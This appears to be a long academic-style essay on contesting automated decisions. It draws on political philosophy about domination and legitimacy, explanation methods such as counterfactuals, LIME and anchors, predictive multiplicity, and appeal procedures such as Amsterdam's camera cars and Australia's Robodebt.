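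The bank does badly on several of these requirements. It keeps its threshold secret and can change its rule without notice whenever it retrains the model. A model adopted last month may count a late payment from five years ago, when the applicant could not have taken the new rule into account. If her neighbourhood's default rate counts against her, she may have to move house to comply.

Fuller was writing about law, and nobody has to obey a lender's rule. But anyone who will need a mortgage has to plan around lenders' rules much as they plan around the law.

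Software can help meet the requirement that officials follow the rules, because it doesn't get tired or dislike anyone. The lawyer Eugene Volokh therefore recommends evaluating AI judges by their output. Tasioulas objects that a decision can match the law by coincidence, and that people are owed a decision reached *because* of the law.

This is the kind of reciprocity institutions can most easily provide. A bank can publish its rule, announce changes and keep to what it announced, and a developer can do much the same with its behaviour specification and system prompt. These duties protect people's ability to plan, but they do not make the rules fair. A bank could fulfil them by announcing a threshold of 0.99 a year in advance and applying it faithfully to everyone, even if that threshold were unfair.

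### Power that nobody can check

A developer that voluntarily publishes its rules, gives reasons and listens to complaints could still stop doing so at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that its users are therefore not fully free, however well it treats them.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares his view of freedom with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something prevents the option the person prefers. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so he required every option to be open, like a row of doors, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can close them at will, because people then go through only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit (2009) illustrates the same point with a rider who lets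 the reins hang slack but stays in the saddle.

He calls this condition domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's definition to algorithms and the companies that develop them. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it could interfere with the other,
2. it could do so whenever it liked and without having to answer for it, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

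A bank that answers to nobody fits this definition easily. An assistant's developer doesn't remove any options, but Pettit also counts misrepresenting an option as a hindrance, such as by manipulating how someone sees it. A developer can make staying with a partner look cowardly. Hamilton shows that such power can affect people before anyone uses it. A man shopping secretly for an engagement ring browses in private mode before any advertisement has appeared, because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise.

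Domination also covers a case that the tests of manipulation handled badly, that of an assistant that leans towards careers although nobody intended it to. Pettit counts only more or less intentional acts as interference, so this unintended lean doesn't qualify. But the developer can decide how the assistant leans, and if the developer never has to answer to users, it dominates them whatever it decides.

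Hamilton takes the term "antipower" from Pettit and uses it for the reciprocal power that people need over those who govern their lives. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that a state can keep its power without it being arbitrary if people can effectively contest its decisions. They need reasons they can dispute, a way to raise objections and a forum that will hear them properly. Those who object won't always win, but in *On the People's Terms* (2012) he suggested that someone who loses should be able to see it as tough luck and not as the work of a will she has no control over. An applicant could see a refusal as tough luck if people like her had been able to challenge the threshold and it had survived.

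Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account. They argue that unused power reduces freedom only by making interference more likely, so users are almost entirely free if the developer almost certainly won't abuse its position. Pettit would reply that these users still depend on the developer's goodwill. The dispute matters less for AI assistants than it might seem, because users who can't tell whether a developer is steering them have no good way to estimate the probability of interference, which Carter and Kramer's account relies on.

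Another worry is that the definition covers too much, since any friend could mislead the man about the job. But a friend who did so might lose his friendship, so she can't interfere with impunity. She also advises far fewer people.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, come close to the opposite conclusion, that automated government can reduce domination. Software has no will of its own, and when it replaces officials, people such as benefits claimants no longer have to please them or worry about their moods and discretion. But whoever sets up the system still has discretion. Hamilton reports that Sparks and Jayaram recognise this and want citizens to have equal influence over officials, so that an algorithm doesn't just carry out its creators' wishes. Inconsistent officials also had one advantage. A loan applicant refused by one officer could try another, but she gets the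 same answer everywhere if every branch uses the same model.

### Unequal knowledge

A user who wanted to keep a developer in check would first have to know what it was doing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the difficulty with a model from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Economists distinguish three ways in which the principal can be at a disadvantage, and all three apply to the man with the job offer:

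- **Hidden information.** He can't fully assess an assistant's qualities before he starts relying on it.
- **Hidden action.** He can't observe whether an answer served his interests or the company's.
- **Non-verifiability.** Even if he becomes convinced of a slant, he may be unable to prove it to a court or regulator.

In the idealised model, a principal with the same information as the agent could write a contract that keeps the agent in line. Even with that information, the man couldn't do this, because companies usually decide which goals an assistant pursues. The loan applicant did not delegate anything to the bank's software at all. LaCroix therefore treats whose interests count as a separate question from who knows what. A system can be transparent, do what its owner wants and still work against the people it affects. If the bank published its threshold, the applicant would know why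 she was refused but would have no more power to change the threshold.

Giving users better information would help, since the developer can study millions of conversations while each user sees only their own. But it would not by itself make the relationship reciprocal.

### Who gave developers this power

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* distinguishes alignment, roughly that a system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which requires that the people subject to its power regard that power as rightful. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore lack legitimacy. The paper's main evidence comes from social media, which gave people much greater reach but led many to ask why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions about content. According to the paper, such procedures can justify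 how a company moderates speech without justifying its power to do so. Developers that write constitutions for their models face the same difficulty.

The paper recommends putting private AI power under publicly made rules, such as binding law, and giving people ways to challenge those rules. This would give a developer's power a better basis than the company's own promises. It wouldn't guarantee that users were free of domination, because, as Hamilton notes, a democratic majority's moral standards can also violate a minority's freedom. Public acceptance wouldn't show that users were free of domination either, since people can be content with a master who treats them well.

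Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that individual rights to transparency, contest and redress do not address how AI systems reorganise public life as a whole. They have a point, since a single complaint about career advice cannot reveal a slant across millions of conversations. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They mean this as a description of how the systems function, not a claim that the systems are persons. Even so, it could give developers an excuse to present a system as being in charge, when the developers can retrain it.

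### Switching to a rival

The developer can reply that nobody has to use its assistant. The political theorist Robert Taylor develops this idea in *Exit Left* (2017). He argues that people who care about domination should value competitive markets, because a company has little arbitrary power over customers who can easily leave.

This is a good argument when leaving is easy and customers can see what they are leaving. Suppose an assistant's slant does a user an amount of harm *L*, of which he notices a share *q*, and the time and trouble of switching are as bad for him as an amount of harm *c*. He leaves only if *qL* > *c*, so the developer can let the harm grow to *c*/*q* before it loses him. If *c* is 2, that limit is 2 when he notices all the harm and 20 when he notices only a tenth of it. Real users don't calculate like this, but the example shows why competition gives weak protection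 against influence that people rarely notice.

Kirk and colleagues expect an assistant that has accumulated information about its user to be harder to replace than a generic one. The man may also gain little by switching if the rival assistant has a similar lean, as the comparisons of models' values suggest it might.

Competition can even discourage developers from correcting faults. In the writing experiments described earlier, people liked the AI text less often after researchers made it exaggerate less. A developer that corrected such a fault could lose customers to one that didn't.

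The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving from complaining in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A company that loses a customer learns that something was wrong but not what. Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so fewer remain to press for improvement. If everyone who dislikes career-centred advice moved to another app, the original developer might conclude from its remaining users that the advice was fine. The man's partner was never a customer, so she can't leave.

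### Whether other institutions are any better

Newspapers, churches and employers also influence people who have little say in return, and real courts often fall short of the ideal that Tasioulas describes. He concedes that judges' explanations may be little better than after-the-fact rationalisations, but replies that human judging at least makes answerability possible, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is little comfort to someone waiting for a hearing, and Tasioulas mentions backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A person at the back of such a queue might reasonably prefer a quick decision from software to waiting for a judge they may never see.

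It would be unfair to reject AI systems for lacking a reciprocity that existing institutions don't provide either. But an employer's failure to listen to its staff doesn't excuse a developer for ignoring its users. People fought for elections, trade unions and rights of appeal because powerful institutions were not answering to them.

The case for a right to contest is strongest where people can't leave. The loan applicant has some choice because a bank with a threshold of 0.83 would lend to her, but she would have none if every lender bought its scores from the same supplier. A benefits claimant can't take her claim to a rival agency, and a student can't ask another examination board to grade the paper he has already sat. They can only accept an unfavourable decision or challenge it.

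## What a person needs to know to challenge a decision

A person who challenges a decision needs a reason that the organisation ought to accept, and an explanation of the decision may not contain one. Suppose the loan applicant tries the bank with the threshold of 0.83. Her first bank's estimate of 0.86 would be enough there, but the second bank's own model gives her 0.79. It refuses her and explains that her income and the size of the loan counted most. She now knows roughly why she was refused, but not whether the bank made a mistake.

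*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations, which clarify how a decision came about, from justifications, which show that it is acceptable. If a bank refuses a man a loan and tells him his age counted against him, it has explained the refusal but hasn't justified it under anti-discrimination law. To justify it, the bank would have to add, for example, that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire. He could then check whether the bank applied this policy properly, or ask why retirement matters if his pension would cover the instalments.

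Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish "mechanistic" information, such as how a model weighs features, from "intentional" information, such as the system's purpose. They find that research on explainable AI has mostly supplied the mechanistic kind.

It is less clear whose standard a justification has to meet. Muralidharan and Savulescu want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct, which they think serves contestability better than openness about its inner workings. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues argue in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026) that decisions must be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. An applicant could understand why her refusal is correct by the bank's standard and still reject that standard.

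### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues use the bank's own standard, which lets them define precisely what counts as a mistake. They compare three decisions, where 1 means lending and 0 means refusing:

- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The bank should lend if she would repay and refuse if she wouldn't.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true proportion of people with her features who repay, so this is the best the bank could do at its threshold with the features it has chosen.
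- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. It depends on the model's estimate and on whatever the bank has in its records.

Suppose that 87 in a hundred people with her features repay, and that she would be one of them. Both correct decisions are then to lend, but the bank refuses because 0.79 is below 0.83. Neither she nor the bank can see the 87 or her future, so she needs indirect evidence. Freiesleben and his colleagues rank what she might show in four levels, with the strongest grounds at the top:

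| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would repay | A neglected document |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose features warrant a loan at its threshold | A corrected record, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with nearly the same record | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
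| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with nearly the same record, though the decision may be right | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

The two lower levels are weak grounds for a challenge, because most models are wrong somewhere. A decision can be wrong at one of the two upper levels and right at the other. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to someone whose features warranted one but who would have lost her job and defaulted. That refusal would be epistemically wrong but normatively right.

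### What common explanations can show

Many explanation methods change a model's inputs and record how its output changes. Legal scholars and computer scientists have hoped that people would spot mistakes by comparing the results with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three such methods, using examples from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records.

A counterfactual explanation gives a very similar record that would have received the opposite decision. For example, the model refused one applicant in the data who asked for a loan of 1,344, but it would have approved a larger loan of 1,382 with everything else unchanged. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, and the bank could correct it by refusing both. Freiesleben and colleagues give an invented example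 in which the model approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5. One applicant has a true chance of 0.20, gets an estimate of 0.40, and is refused. A similar applicant has a true chance just over 0.25, gets an estimate just over 0.50, and receives a loan. The model was right to refuse the first applicant and wrong to approve the second.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, generates many slightly altered versions of a record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features raise or lower the estimated chance of repayment for people like the applicant. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, the loan amount had a positive weight, so asking for more raised the estimate. If larger loans are riskier, and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, at least one estimate for a similar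 application must be wrong. The decisions may still be right. For example, if the true chances are 0.75 for a smaller loan and 0.70 for a larger one, and the model swaps them, a bank with a threshold of 0.83 would still be right to refuse both.

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision about people like the applicant. A second, simpler model refused everyone who had a certain current-account status and wanted a loan of more than 31.5 months. An applicant might answer that people with good savings should get loans of that length. Ten records in the data fitted both the model's rule and the applicant's, so if the applicant's rule is right, the model is wrong about some of these people.

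Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that an anchor, too, reveals only an error in a nearby case. That conclusion depends on whom the sensible rule covers, and in the example they use to prove it, the rule doesn't cover the person challenging the decision. If an applicant's savings are sufficient grounds for a loan, the refusal is wrong in her own case. But then the anchor adds little, because her argument rests on the savings rule, which she would have to prove to the bank.

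The loan of 1,382 is an extreme case, because the researchers searched all the rejected applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The model was also poor, getting about 68% of test cases right when approving everyone would have got about 70% right. The example therefore shows what can happen, but not how often. Common sense can also mislead, because two applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but only the older one can legally sign for a loan.

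Explanations may be more useful to someone who isn't trying to prove an error. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) describes a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A woman who took parental leave has little to argue with if the lender's letter says only that career breaks counted against her. If the lender shows her the rule, she can object that it penalises parents. That objection would stand even if the model had perfectly estimated her chance of repaying.

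### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Training a model involves arbitrary choices that hardly affect its overall accuracy but can change the decision about one person. Suppose the bank trains a second model by the same process and on the same data, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The second model is just as accurate, but it gives the applicant a score of 0.86 instead of 0.79, and with that score she would get the loan she was refused. The bank has no better evidence for the first model than for the second. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

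Two models are too few to measure the disagreement, so suppose the bank trains ten, and six refuse her while four would lend. At the bank's threshold, one of these decisions is epistemically correct. If it is lending, six of the ten models are wrong about her, and if it is refusing, four are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

P(the model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share of models that lend, share that refuse)

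Freiesleben and colleagues include such disagreement between models among the evidence that can warrant reversal. It is a reason to doubt the refusal, but it doesn't establish that she should get the loan, because the refusal could be correct even though the models disagree. The average of 0.79 and 0.86 is 0.825, so a bank that averaged the two would still turn her down. A bank that lent to everyone who passed under at least one model would in effect have lowered its threshold. It seems more reasonable to treat disagreement as grounds for a second look by someone with more information. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations tell the individual about the disagreement, and that they pick the models to compare at random and without regard to her record, which would prevent either side from choosing models that suit it.

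A wrong entry in the record is a much stronger ground. Suppose the bank recorded her monthly income as 2,400 when it is 4,200, and the correction moves her estimate from 0.79 to 0.88. The bank could keep the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. To find such a mistake, she has to see the whole record, not just what she typed into the form, because the bank may also hold duplicate entries or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give her "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of alternative records and find out whether a correction matters before trying to prove it.

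The record may also be accurate but leave out something important. Suppose every model puts the applicant's chance of repaying at about 0.79, but she has a signed contract for a permanent job, and 95 in a hundred people with her features and such a contract repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, on the principle that a decision should take account of everything known. They compare it to the drafts and notes a student might show when accused of cheating. The bank has no model that includes job contracts, so she has to persuade its staff that the contract raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision.

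They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This is true if a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, but not if the threshold is 0.83, as it would be for a bank that earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default. Suppose such a bank lends to 100 applicants who each have a 0.85 chance of repaying. Fifteen default, so it has made 15 wrong decisions, and its profit is 85 − 75 = 10. New documents then show that 50 of the applicants have a chance of 0.90 and the other 50 a chance of 0.80. The bank now lends only to the 50 at 0.90. Five of them default, and its profit rises to 45 − 25 = 20. But it has also refused 40 people who would have repaid, so it has made 45 wrong decisions. More evidence is guaranteed to help only if one weighs the mistakes as the bank does.

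### When the objection is to the bank's norms

The bank with the 0.83 threshold also refused a man whose estimate was 0.80. Suppose his record is accurate, every model gives him an estimate close to 0.80, and he has no further documents. He objects that the bank weighs a default five times as heavily as a repaid loan and ignores the harm of refusing people who would repay. None of the three kinds of evidence helps him, because the bank has followed its own norms exactly. Freiesleben and colleagues leave objections to those norms aside. They note, however, that a decision can be epistemically correct and still reproduce discrimination present in the data.

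His objection calls for different information: the threshold, the costs behind it, how many people it excludes who would have repaid, and who would pay if the bank lowered it. Hardly any of this is about him, so even a perfect explanation of his own case would leave it out. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) proposes tools that would let people check for themselves whether decisions are fair, whereas most earlier work on fairness served practitioners. What-if access could also help a little here. If an applicant changes only her neighbourhood and the estimate rises, she has found an input she may want to dispute.

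Henin and Le Métayer's *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021) sets out a formal way for people to contest a decision by reference to norms. Its interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone must first write out all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength.

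Computational argumentation is the study of arguments that software can represent and compare. Dignum and colleagues use it to turn an appeal into a dialogue in which the person and the organisation's representative take turns. The representative can open with an unsupported claim that a loan should be refused, but must give a reason if the person simply denies it. In a dispute combined from their examples, the representative says that the applicant can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that unemployed people under 25 can have one, and the representative points out that her identity card shows she is 26. Each reply has to be stronger than the argument it attacks, and whoever runs out of replies loses. Unsupported claims are the weakest arguments and facts from the record are the strongest, though a person can still show that the record is wrong. The ranking of other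 arguments depends on the context.

Dignum and colleagues include "The decision is not fair" in their list of possible arguments, so the man with the estimate of 0.80 could at least raise his objection. The bank would answer that its lending policy sets the threshold at 0.83. He would then win only if fairness ranked above policy, which is unlikely if the bank wrote the ranking. Dignum and colleagues accept that software could arbitrate only if the institution had a strict list of permitted arguments. They add that people could contest the list itself, but this would help him only if someone other than the bank settled that dispute. Even if he lost, the dialogue would show exactly which policy led to his refusal, unlike the bank's letter.

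Leofante and colleagues require that a contestable system also have a way to correct any problems a challenge reveals. In their example, the lender might rewrite its rule so that breaks for parental leave or training no longer count as interruptions, which would help the next parent as well as the one who complained. But software can apply such an exception only after someone with authority over the rule has accepted the argument for it. These proposals are also at an early stage. Researchers have built a prototype arbitrator for the kind of dialogue that Dignum and colleagues describe, but say the approach still needs empirical validation.

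### Trade secrets and gaming

A bank has reasons not to disclose everything applicants might want. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that what-if access could expose a company's model, and that training extra models and answering every submission costs money. Copying is a realistic worry if the model is simple. If people know that the model is a standard formula with one weight for each of 20 features plus a constant, they could work out the weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen queries with exact answers. The bank could limit each person to a few queries, but applicants could pool their answers.

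People could also game the model. The applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 could have asked for 1,382 and got it without becoming any more likely to repay. But this objection applies mainly to information about features. Applicants can't work out how to raise their estimated chance of repaying from the threshold of 0.83, or from the fact that the bank weighs a default at 5 and a repaid loan at 1. Competitors might learn something about the bank's margins, but the figures people need to dispute the bank's values are safer to publish than the details they need to find errors in its model.

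Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest becomes meaningless if people can't get this information, and they argue that European data protection law already entitles people to much of it. They also question whether an organisation that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. Their argument is convincing for showing people their own records, which costs little, but less so for training ten models, which might be a burden for a small lender.

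### Using technical evidence without help

Most loan applicants would not know what to do with the predictions of ten models. Moreira and colleagues account for this in their formal definition by requiring that every person affected be able to use an explanation to challenge a decision with the capabilities they have. Their overall measure also includes the success rate of the least successful group. If experts won 90% of their challenges and everyone else won 10%, that part of the score would be 10%.

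Even lawyers struggle with technical evidence. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in the United States, including 13 public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer. They asked about software the government uses to identify and convict people, including facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

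Defence lawyers sometimes didn't know that software was involved. Several interviewees thought the police were hiding their use of facial recognition and mentioning only an eyewitness, though the software might have chosen the face that the witness then picked out. DNA reports did not always name the program, and when they didn't, a lawyer had to recognise it from the wording. A traditional report might give the probability that a random person would match the sample, while a report based on the software compares how probable the evidence is under two accounts of whose DNA is in the sample.

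Some of the information they asked for did not exist. One interviewee requested bug reports from a company that had none. Another said that police had to keep only the first eight of about 200 faces a search returned. Other information existed, but companies called it a trade secret. The DNA programs' results depend on the hypothesis the laboratory enters, which was typically the prosecution's. A defender could ask for another run with a different hypothesis, but some laboratories told the prosecutor about such requests, which revealed the defence's strategy.

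They also had to persuade judges and jurors who, in their view, trusted machines too readily and mistook very large numbers for certainty. They needed experts to help with this, but experts were scarce and sometimes weren't paid until the end of a case. One defender said the difference between having experts in the office and not having them was "night and day". Another valued lawyers who can translate between analysts and their colleagues. Few offices can afford such staff. According to a 2019 report that Jin and Salehi cite, some public defenders in New Orleans had so many cases that they could spend only about seven minutes on each client.

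The study gives only the defence's view, and 17 people can't represent the whole country. Lending also differs from prosecution. A bank loses money when it refuses people who would repay, so it has some reason to welcome their evidence. But a loan applicant usually has no lawyer or judge, as a defendant does. She can spot a wrong income or produce a job contract by herself, but a regulator or a consumer organisation would have to compare ten models for her. The man who disputes the threshold needs less expertise. Anyone can understand the complaint that 80 in a hundred people like him would have repaid, but he can't make it unless the bank discloses the figure.

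Winning one case may not make the next any easier. Several defenders told Jin and Salehi that when they came close to seriously challenging the software evidence, the prosecution or the company withdrew it, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. They generally accepted, because their duty was to their current client. The client was better off, but nobody had examined the software in court, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start from the beginning.

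## How appeals against automated decisions work

Most people who dispute an automated decision appeal to the organisation that made it, without hiring a lawyer. The organisation has usually designed the appeal procedure, and if the procedure is bad, an appeal with a good argument can fail before anyone reads it.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly good procedure for parking fines in Amsterdam. Cars fitted with cameras drive through the city while software reads number plates and looks them up in a national parking register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an employee of the company that runs the system uses four photos to check that the software read the plate correctly and that the driver wasn't, say, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If in doubt, the employee sends a colleague by motor scooter. The owner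 gets a fine only after these checks. She then has six weeks to object on a website, where she can see the photos, and a third-party service will object for her free of charge.

### From notice to remedy

To appeal a decision, a person must first know about it. A car owner in Amsterdam knows about her fine because she receives it, but other people are not always told. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using automated decision software had failed to tell people about decisions, explain them properly or say how to appeal. Even someone who is told of a decision may not be told that software made it. A benefits claimant who thinks an official misjudged her will argue with the official instead of asking which records the software matched to her name.

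The organisation also decides which objections count. The car owner can say that the software misread her plate or that she was unloading. If she thinks the city charges too much for parking, or shouldn't patrol it with cameras, the objection website is presumably the wrong place to say so. An online form can exclude such arguments without any written policy, by leaving them off its menu of reasons.

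An appeals process must also define who may file. A traffic fine goes to the car's owner, who may have lent the car to a friend. If only the person named in a decision can appeal, a child whose mother loses her benefits cannot, and claimants who suspect that the same fault affected all of them cannot appeal as a group.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research from organisational psychology in which people considered an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. The software equivalent is rerunning the same model on the same record, which normally gives the same answer. A human reviewer is no improvement if she sees only what the software saw, or can recommend a different decision but not make it.

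The reviewer should then give reasons that answer the person's argument, but some appeals get no reply. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, 230 of whom had appealed against a decision. Many of those who appealed had trouble. They often got no instructions on how to appeal, and some never heard back. People with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a survey, so it can't show how common these basic failures are.

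Winning an appeal may not repair the damage the decision caused. A claimant who gets her benefits back after three months may already have lost her flat. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* includes compensation in redress, alongside contesting decisions and changing their outcomes. Continuing her payments until the appeal was over would have helped her more.

A successful appeal may leave the system unchanged. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared people's benefits with their tax records and sent them debt notices. Many of the debts were based on averaged income. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, so the software records her as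 earning money while she claimed. She sends in her payslips and a reviewer cancels the debt. But her appeal concerned only her own debt, so the software still averages income and will make the same mistake about other seasonal workers.

### Four procedures that handle complaints in bulk

Companies handled complaints in bulk long before machine learning became common. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) compare four existing procedures to determine what a right to contest AI decisions should include. They distinguish laws that set out the procedure in advance, such as deadlines and what a notice must contain, from laws that only say people may contest. They also distinguish laws that provide only a process from those that specify grounds on which a person can win.

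| | The law fixes the steps | The law leaves the steps open |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a process | US copyright complaints about online content | The European right to contest automated decisions |
| A process and specific grounds | US credit card disputes | The European "right to be forgotten" |

The credit card procedure is the most favorable of the four to the person complaining. A cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing, and the law lists which errors qualify, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The card company must settle the matter within two billing cycles and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

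The copyright procedure is just as exact but favours the copyright owner. A platform keeps its legal protection if it promptly removes a video after a copyright owner complains. The person who uploaded the video can object, but the platform then waits at least ten business days before restoring it, and leaves it offline if the copyright owner goes to court. A video about an election the following week would therefore return only after the vote, when restoring it would do the uploader little good.

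The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to stop showing certain results for their name, such as an old report of a debt they have since paid. The company has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, so a private business makes a judgement about values in every case. The European right to contest automated decisions is even vaguer. As Lyons and her colleagues note, official guidance suggests an internal review but doesn't specify how the organisation should carry it out.

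Private companies run most of these procedures because courts couldn't keep up. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and users appeal 1% of the removals. At five minutes each, the 10,000 appeals take 833 hours, a full day's work for about 104 reviewers. Eleven reviewers could handle them at thirty seconds each, but nobody can weigh an argument in that time. Because the company pays the reviewers and writes the procedure, it has an obvious reason to prefer the shorter reviews.

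Fixed rules, such as a deadline or a freeze on payments, protect people because they bind the company. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee the complaint, and a list of billing errors would not cover an objection to a bank's threshold. An open-ended right allows that objection but leaves the bank free to decide what to do about it. A sensible law might fix the timetable and leave the grounds for appeal open. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right in addition to system-wide measures such as audits, which most American proposals had focused on.

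### Designing a system for appeals

Even a good procedure fails if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its decision. Alfrink and colleagues' 2022 design framework therefore covers the system itself. It includes five features:

- safeguards that limit what the software can do alone, such as a second, independent program that checks decisions and refers disagreements to a person
- controls that let staff override a decision, or let the person affected add information that the software lacked
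- explanations that cover the organisation's reasons as well as the model's workings, backed by records of the model, inputs and rules in use at the time
- a way to request human review, in which both sides exchange arguments
- tools for outside scrutiny, such as documentation and current performance figures, which people can use even if they have no decision of their own to dispute

The framework also has six working practices. Before building anything, an organisation assesses the likely harms, and it can refuse to accept a finished system that people cannot contest. During design, the people affected argue with developers about alternatives. Developers test the system and collect feedback before launch, and afterwards they monitor it and use appeals to find faults. Throughout, the organisation teaches users what the system can and can't do, and outside bodies monitor it.

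If Robodebt's designers had followed these practices, a seasonal worker in an early workshop could have pointed out the problem with averaging. A workshop on the bank's threshold might not reach agreement, because the interests of applicants who want loans conflict with those of borrowers who would pay for extra defaults.

The framework is based on a review of mostly theoretical academic papers. To explore how it might work in practice, Alfrink and colleagues made a video about an imaginary camera car designed to be open to dispute and discussed it with 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. The civil servants said that it would be difficult to find participants who represent the city's residents, that new procedures would need to connect with existing democratic ones, and that cities would need more capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. These warnings are useful because they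 come from people who would have to do the work, but they can't show whether drivers would get wrong fines cancelled more often.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting a mistake corrected

Being able to contest a result can make it seem fairer, as research on procedural justice would suggest. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which software divided things among the members of a group. Participants considered the outcome fairer when they could correct it.

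*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on appeals against social media companies' moderation decisions. Participants faced an account suspension under one of several appeal designs or with no appeal. They rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision-making was and how much control they felt they had. No appeal design produced better ratings than having no appeal.

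Participants' appeals suggest a reason. They disputed the suspension but also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A form that can only restore one account doesn't address these broader objections, and participants may have realised this while filling it in.

In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge loan decisions with high or low stakes. They varied separately whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the outcome. Explanations improved people's view of how well the process informed applicants, and the ability to contest improved their view of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, although a study of this size could miss a small one. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating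 Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that the mere presence of human oversight may not make a system seem fairer.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary review procedures that differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. This is compatible with Yurrita's finding, since someone may not care whether a human oversees the software in general but still want to talk to one after a refusal. Participants also associated the fairest procedure with the best chance of a favourable outcome. If that is partly what people mean by "fair", a company could raise its fairness ratings by granting more appeals, including ones that should fail.

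All of these experiments measured how people felt or what they preferred, not how many wrong decisions an appeal corrected. A polite hearing can please people without changing anything, while a nightly check might restore a wrongly suspended account without giving its owner any say. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) argues that people often judge fairness from incomplete or inaccurate ideas of how a system works, so their ratings are weak evidence about its errors.

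To measure how well appeals correct errors, researchers would need a different experiment, using decisions whose right answers they know. They could plant errors in half of a set of loan files, assign the files at random to different appeal procedures, and count how many errors each procedure corrects and how many sound decisions it overturns. This would work for errors such as a wrong income or a missing document, but not for a disputed threshold, because nobody knows what the right threshold is.

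### Whether reviewers defer to the software

Kaminski and Urban warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, may prejudice reviewers against anyone who challenges a machine's decision. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In the first two, with about 1,500 participants in total, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, participants were also more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from a human or an algorithm.

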